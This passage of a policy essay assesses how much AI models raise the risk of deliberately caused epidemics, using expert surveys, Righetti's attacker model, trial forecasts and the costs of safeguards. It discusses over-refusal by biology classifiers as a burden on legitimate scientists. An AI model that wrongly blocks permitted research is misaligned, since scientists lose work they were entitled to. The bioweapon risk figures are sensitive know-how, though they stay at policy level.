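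TIME reported the survey in July 2025 under a headline about today's AI making pandemics five times more likely. The experts had estimated the risk in 2028 with and without the assumption that a model had passed a particular test. But SecureBio had found by then that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team, which most participants hadn't expected until after 2030. Open Philanthropy probably helped pay for the comparison between o3 and the team through a small March 2025 grant for testing groups of experts.

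It doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5 per cent. Someone who expects models to reach a score in the 2030s may picture a model that also has many other abilities that would help an attacker. If a much less capable model gets the same score in 2025, the score is a weaker warning than that person assumed. The experts may have misjudged what the test measured, even if they were right that the model they pictured would be dangerous.

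The sample is another reason for caution, although most of the experts had doctorates and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The researchers recruited from leading molecular biology laboratories and an engineering biology consortium, but also from AI-biosecurity workshops and biosecurity think tanks, whose members are more likely to take the danger seriously. They invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, but only about 3 per cent completed the survey. People who thought the subject overblown had little reason to spend that long on it.

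Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the institute. It first gave two grants totalling $6.3 million, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records a further $10.08 million in February 2025. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Tripwire Capability Evaluations* records another $358,850 in October 2024 to define and forecast test results that would signal danger. That description fits the survey, which began two months later, but the record doesn't name it. The survey's co-authors also included SecureBio's Seth Donoughe and Emily Soice, who led the MIT classroom exercise of 2023.

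### What the rise would mean in deaths

A rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent is 1.2 percentage points. Multiplying that by 100,000 deaths gives 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. This is a minimum for a rise of that size, because every epidemic in the question kills more than 100,000 people. If the true rise were a tenth as large, at 0.12 points, the minimum would be 120 extra deaths a year.

The size of the epidemic matters just as much. Righetti assumes that a deliberate epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, so the 1.2-point rise would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year and the 0.12-point rise 3,000. With a toll like that of COVID-19, which he puts at 20 million, even the smaller rise would mean 24,000. Someone who thinks the experts exaggerated the probability tenfold could therefore still reasonably want safeguards, provided they accept that an attacker could cause an epidemic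 that large.

The experts surveyed also estimated how much safeguards would help. Their median forecast rose to 1.25 per cent when they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if developers had to keep frontier models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and if major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for policymakers, describes this as close to the original risk.

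On those figures, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added danger. But a single company can't keep a competitor's weights private or make a DNA supplier check an order, so the forecast supports the whole package more strongly than it supports any one company's classifier.

### Righetti's method

Righetti tried to connect a trial's result to a number of deaths. He considered only "lone wolves", whom he defined as one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. His model multiplies six quantities:

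1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money;
2. the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
3. the share of those who could also get the materials and avoid being stopped;
4. the chance that such a person would try in a given year;
5. the chance that a release would start an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths if it did.

He estimated the first four separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else with enough money. He then changed some of the figures to represent a world in which models had passed two tests. In the first, a trial would find that models raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make influenza virus within three months. In the second, novices using models would write attack plans that scored an average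 of 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, before AI help | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make the virus, with AI help | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Could also manage the rest of the plan | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people a year, before AI help | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
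| Attempts per million capable people a year, with AI help | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Without AI help, about 20,000 of the PhDs could carry out an attack (150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67). If 0.3 in a million of them tried each year, there would be one attempt about every 170 years. Adding the other two groups gives roughly 0.008 attempts a year. Righetti assumed that one release in five would start an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16 per cent. The same calculation with AI help gives about 1.1 per cent. His own figures, from 100,000 computer simulations that varied all the inputs, are 0.15 and 1.05 per cent.

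He estimated that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and valued the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. These are the medians of his simulations, and the average would be higher because a few simulated epidemics were extremely deadly. Multiplying 1.05 per cent by 2.5 million deaths, for example, gives about 26,000. If AI also helped people to find more dangerous viruses, his median estimate would be 52,000.

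The calculation also shows that a trial could measure only part of the danger. If models raised only the science graduates' success in the laboratory, from 1 to 11 per cent, the yearly risk would rise to about 0.5 per cent. That rise is only a third of the total increase. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that models would also help PhDs and other people, and that more people would try once success became easier. The last assumption accounts for nearly half of the increase. It is plausible, but no laboratory trial can test it.

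Before AI help, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the expected attempts, although they are less than 0.1 per cent of the people in the model. With AI help, nearly four-fifths come from the other two groups. The companies' focus on novices therefore makes sense if AI systems give novices substantial help, but trained scientists remain the larger danger if they don't get that help.

### The least certain inputs

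Righetti thinks the best-supported parts of his model are the number of potential attackers and the severity of epidemics. He thinks the weakest are the chance that a capable person would try to cause an epidemic and the chance that a virus they could make would spread.

For the first, Righetti looked for past attackers who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. He judged that about two in 30 years had science degrees, or 0.01 per million people a year. A comparison with plots to kill US presidents suggested a rate of 0.1. Forecasters' answers for the same group ranged from below 0.01 to 100, although he suspects that some misread the question. Public records may also miss many plots. They show about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists he spoke to thought there were more than ten attempts every year.

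For the second, he multiplied a 40 per cent chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker would choose it, and an 80 per cent chance that it would then spread. The product is 16 per cent, which he rounded to 20. In the survey, both experts and superforecasters split into two camps on whether such a design exists. He withheld much of his evidence on this point because it was sensitive, so outsiders can't check the input that would matter most to a sceptic like Montague.

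Persistence also matters, because someone who gives up early is unlikely to succeed. Righetti estimated that of those who spent a month working on such a weapon, about a third would continue for three months and only 8 per cent for a year. So a model that helped only people willing to work for a year would add little to the total risk. To add much more, it would have to help the much larger group who would otherwise give up within a few months.

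Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Righetti chose specialists who had expressed different views, and their medians were broadly similar to his but often lower. The specialists thought AI help would raise the yearly risk from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, and expected deaths only from 5,000 to 7,000. They had read his reasoning first, which may have drawn their answers towards his. Righetti's work also isn't independent of the other evidence. He used to work on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, co-wrote the expert survey he used as an input, and was a senior author of the Active Site trial.

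None of the published trials has shown that models meet Righetti's two tests. In Active Site's trial, the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference in completion was about 7 percentage points, below Righetti's figure of 10, though the tasks were different. Hong and colleagues later estimated that models made completing the three core tasks 1.32 times as likely. If models raised laboratory success by that much for everyone except people with PhDs, and changed nothing else, Righetti's central figures would imply roughly 300 extra expected deaths a year. Those deaths are worth preventing if the safeguards are cheap, but the number is far below his headline estimate.

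Critics can reasonably object that multiplying guesses doesn't turn them into evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the sceptical review of December 2024, called existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature" or limited in their methods and transparency. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar approach to Righetti's and accepts that test scores can't feasibly be converted directly into risk, because the links between them are too complex. It relies instead on the judgement of experts, whose reasons are questioned by superforecasters. But a company that rejects all such estimates still has to decide whether to apply safeguards, and it will be guessing at the same quantities without writing them down. With Righetti's model, a critic can at least change one number and see how much the result changes.

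### How well the forecasters did

The Active Site trial was a rare chance to check predictions in this field. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
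| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected models to help more than they did. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual completion rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they expected models to raise the rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected them to double it. The groups were small and the differences weren't statistically significant, so this isn't good evidence that superforecasters understand laboratories better than virologists do.

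Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI models. They expected models to take until the 2030s to match a team of virologists on an exam, but models did so within a few months. They then expected models to help novices in the laboratory much more than the trial found. Both mistakes weaken the prediction of a fivefold rise, which assumes that a model good enough to pass the exam would also be much more useful to an attacker.

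Parry and colleagues' survey gives a more direct reason to doubt it. They began the work in August 2025 or later, after o3 had matched the virologists, but their forecasters' median for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, the same as the earlier baseline and far below 1.5 per cent. The question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage, and "human-caused" included laboratory accidents. The two surveys' respondents were mostly different people, and some may have expected safeguards to work. But if matching the virologists raised the risk as much as the first survey implied, the second survey's figure should probably have been higher.

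After the trial, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. That was a sensible adjustment to one imprecise result. A quarter of the original forecasts were at or below 0.005 per cent and another quarter were at 1 per cent or more, so the median of 0.3 per cent does not reflect agreement among specialists.

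The forecasters' median probability of an outbreak would rise to 0.7 per cent if a new trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with models and 5 per cent without. They expected only 7 per cent to succeed with models in a 2026 trial, and 11 per cent in 2030. Earlier forecasters badly underestimated models' progress on exams, so companies shouldn't rely on progress being that slow.

### Costs to biologists

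Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their thresholds and applied their stronger safeguards before Active Site and Righetti published their results. A critic could say that the companies chose the priority first and looked for evidence afterwards. Acting first is defensible if the safeguards are provisional, as both companies said theirs were. But a company should then state in advance what result would lead it to relax the safeguards, because they are not provisional if no evidence could end them.

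In the meantime, legitimate users bear much of the burden. Suppose Acme, the invented AI company, receives a million biology questions a day, ten of them from people planning harm. Its classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless questions. It will block nearly 10,000 harmless questions a day, and they will make up more than 99.9 per cent of the questions it blocks. Even an accurate classifier will block mostly harmless questions when attackers are this rare.

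Real companies have the same difficulty because much of the knowledge has both beneficial and harmful uses. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) summarises Financial Times reporting in which a Google DeepMind researcher said that information used to make a vaccine could also help someone create a bioweapon. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier so that it flagged far fewer harmless requests, which suggests that the earlier version had placed a real burden on legitimate users. The retraining also shows that a company can reduce that burden without removing the safeguard.

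Delays to research can also lead to deaths. If safeguards delayed a treatment that would save 1,500 people a year by one month, 125 more people would die. That is about the same as the minimum yearly benefit of preventing the smaller, 0.12-point rise in risk. Preventing the full 1.2-point rise would justify a much longer delay. A proper comparison would require companies to publish how often they block legitimate biologists and how long those biologists wait for access.

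OpenAI's main answer is to give approved scientists a separate model for biology and drug discovery. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI offers it only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access, each with its own safeguards, and a separate plan for academic laboratories at US universities. OpenAI reviews each organisation's application and warns in *Request access* that it may not be able to admit everyone at first.

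Trusted-access schemes can greatly reduce the burden on a large laboratory that already has security staff and can prove what it does. They are likely to help less with a student's independent project, a new company or a scientist at a little-known institution. They are also a better defence against the attackers described in the novice thresholds than against a state that hides a weapons programme inside ordinary research. A novice at home would struggle to pass the checks, but the people in Anthropic's five misuse cases were working scientists, and some may have had institutions willing to vouch for them.

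Some scientists doubt that AI removes the barriers that matter most. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina makes this case in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), written with help from fellow epidemiologist Claire Dillavou. Jetelina thinks the trade-off between how deadly a pathogen is and how easily it spreads is very hard to get around, and that people will have to do the physical lab work for the foreseeable future. She also expects AI to speed up vaccines, treatments and diagnosis. But she doesn't claim that existing defences are enough, and she says nobody knows how much of the barrier is knowledge rather than practical skill.

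Many of the experts Righetti interviewed saw the defences as several layers, none of which would stop every attacker. On this view, even if the laboratory barrier is real, a model can add to the danger by weakening another layer. The remaining layers also limit how much harm the model can do, which is a reason to prefer targeted safeguards to a general ban on biological questions. Righetti calls for "action, but not overreaction" and compares the right response to requiring seatbelts rather than banning cars.

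### Attention to other dangers

Time spent on biology leaves a safety team less time for other work, and forecasters don't consistently rank biology first. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, found that both experts and superforecasters thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters most often expected major harm from AI to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They placed deliberate use of AI as a weapon in a lower group, along with transport accidents. OpenAI's Critical rating for cybersecurity also supports giving cyberattacks at least as much attention as biology.

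These forecasts are mostly about which harms are likely, whereas the case for prioritizing biological risk is about how bad the worst harms could be. A cyberattack might be ten times as likely as an engineered epidemic and still cause fewer expected deaths if the epidemic would kill a hundred times as many people. But the 2022 forecasters were also estimating the likelihood of catastrophes, so the severity of epidemics doesn't fully answer them. A low overall probability also doesn't show that AI companies should do less about biological risk, since they should consider how much their own models add to that probability and how easily they can prevent the increase.

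Righetti found that the risk from lone attackers, before any AI help, ranked well below other public health priorities. He thinks that even if expected deaths were in the tens of thousands, work to prevent them should compete for money with work on natural pandemics and global health. Classifiers protect only the models that have them, while DNA screening and better outbreak detection also help against attackers who use other models or none. If companies and donors neglected those defences to pay for classifiers, the public could be less safe even though the companies' models were safer.
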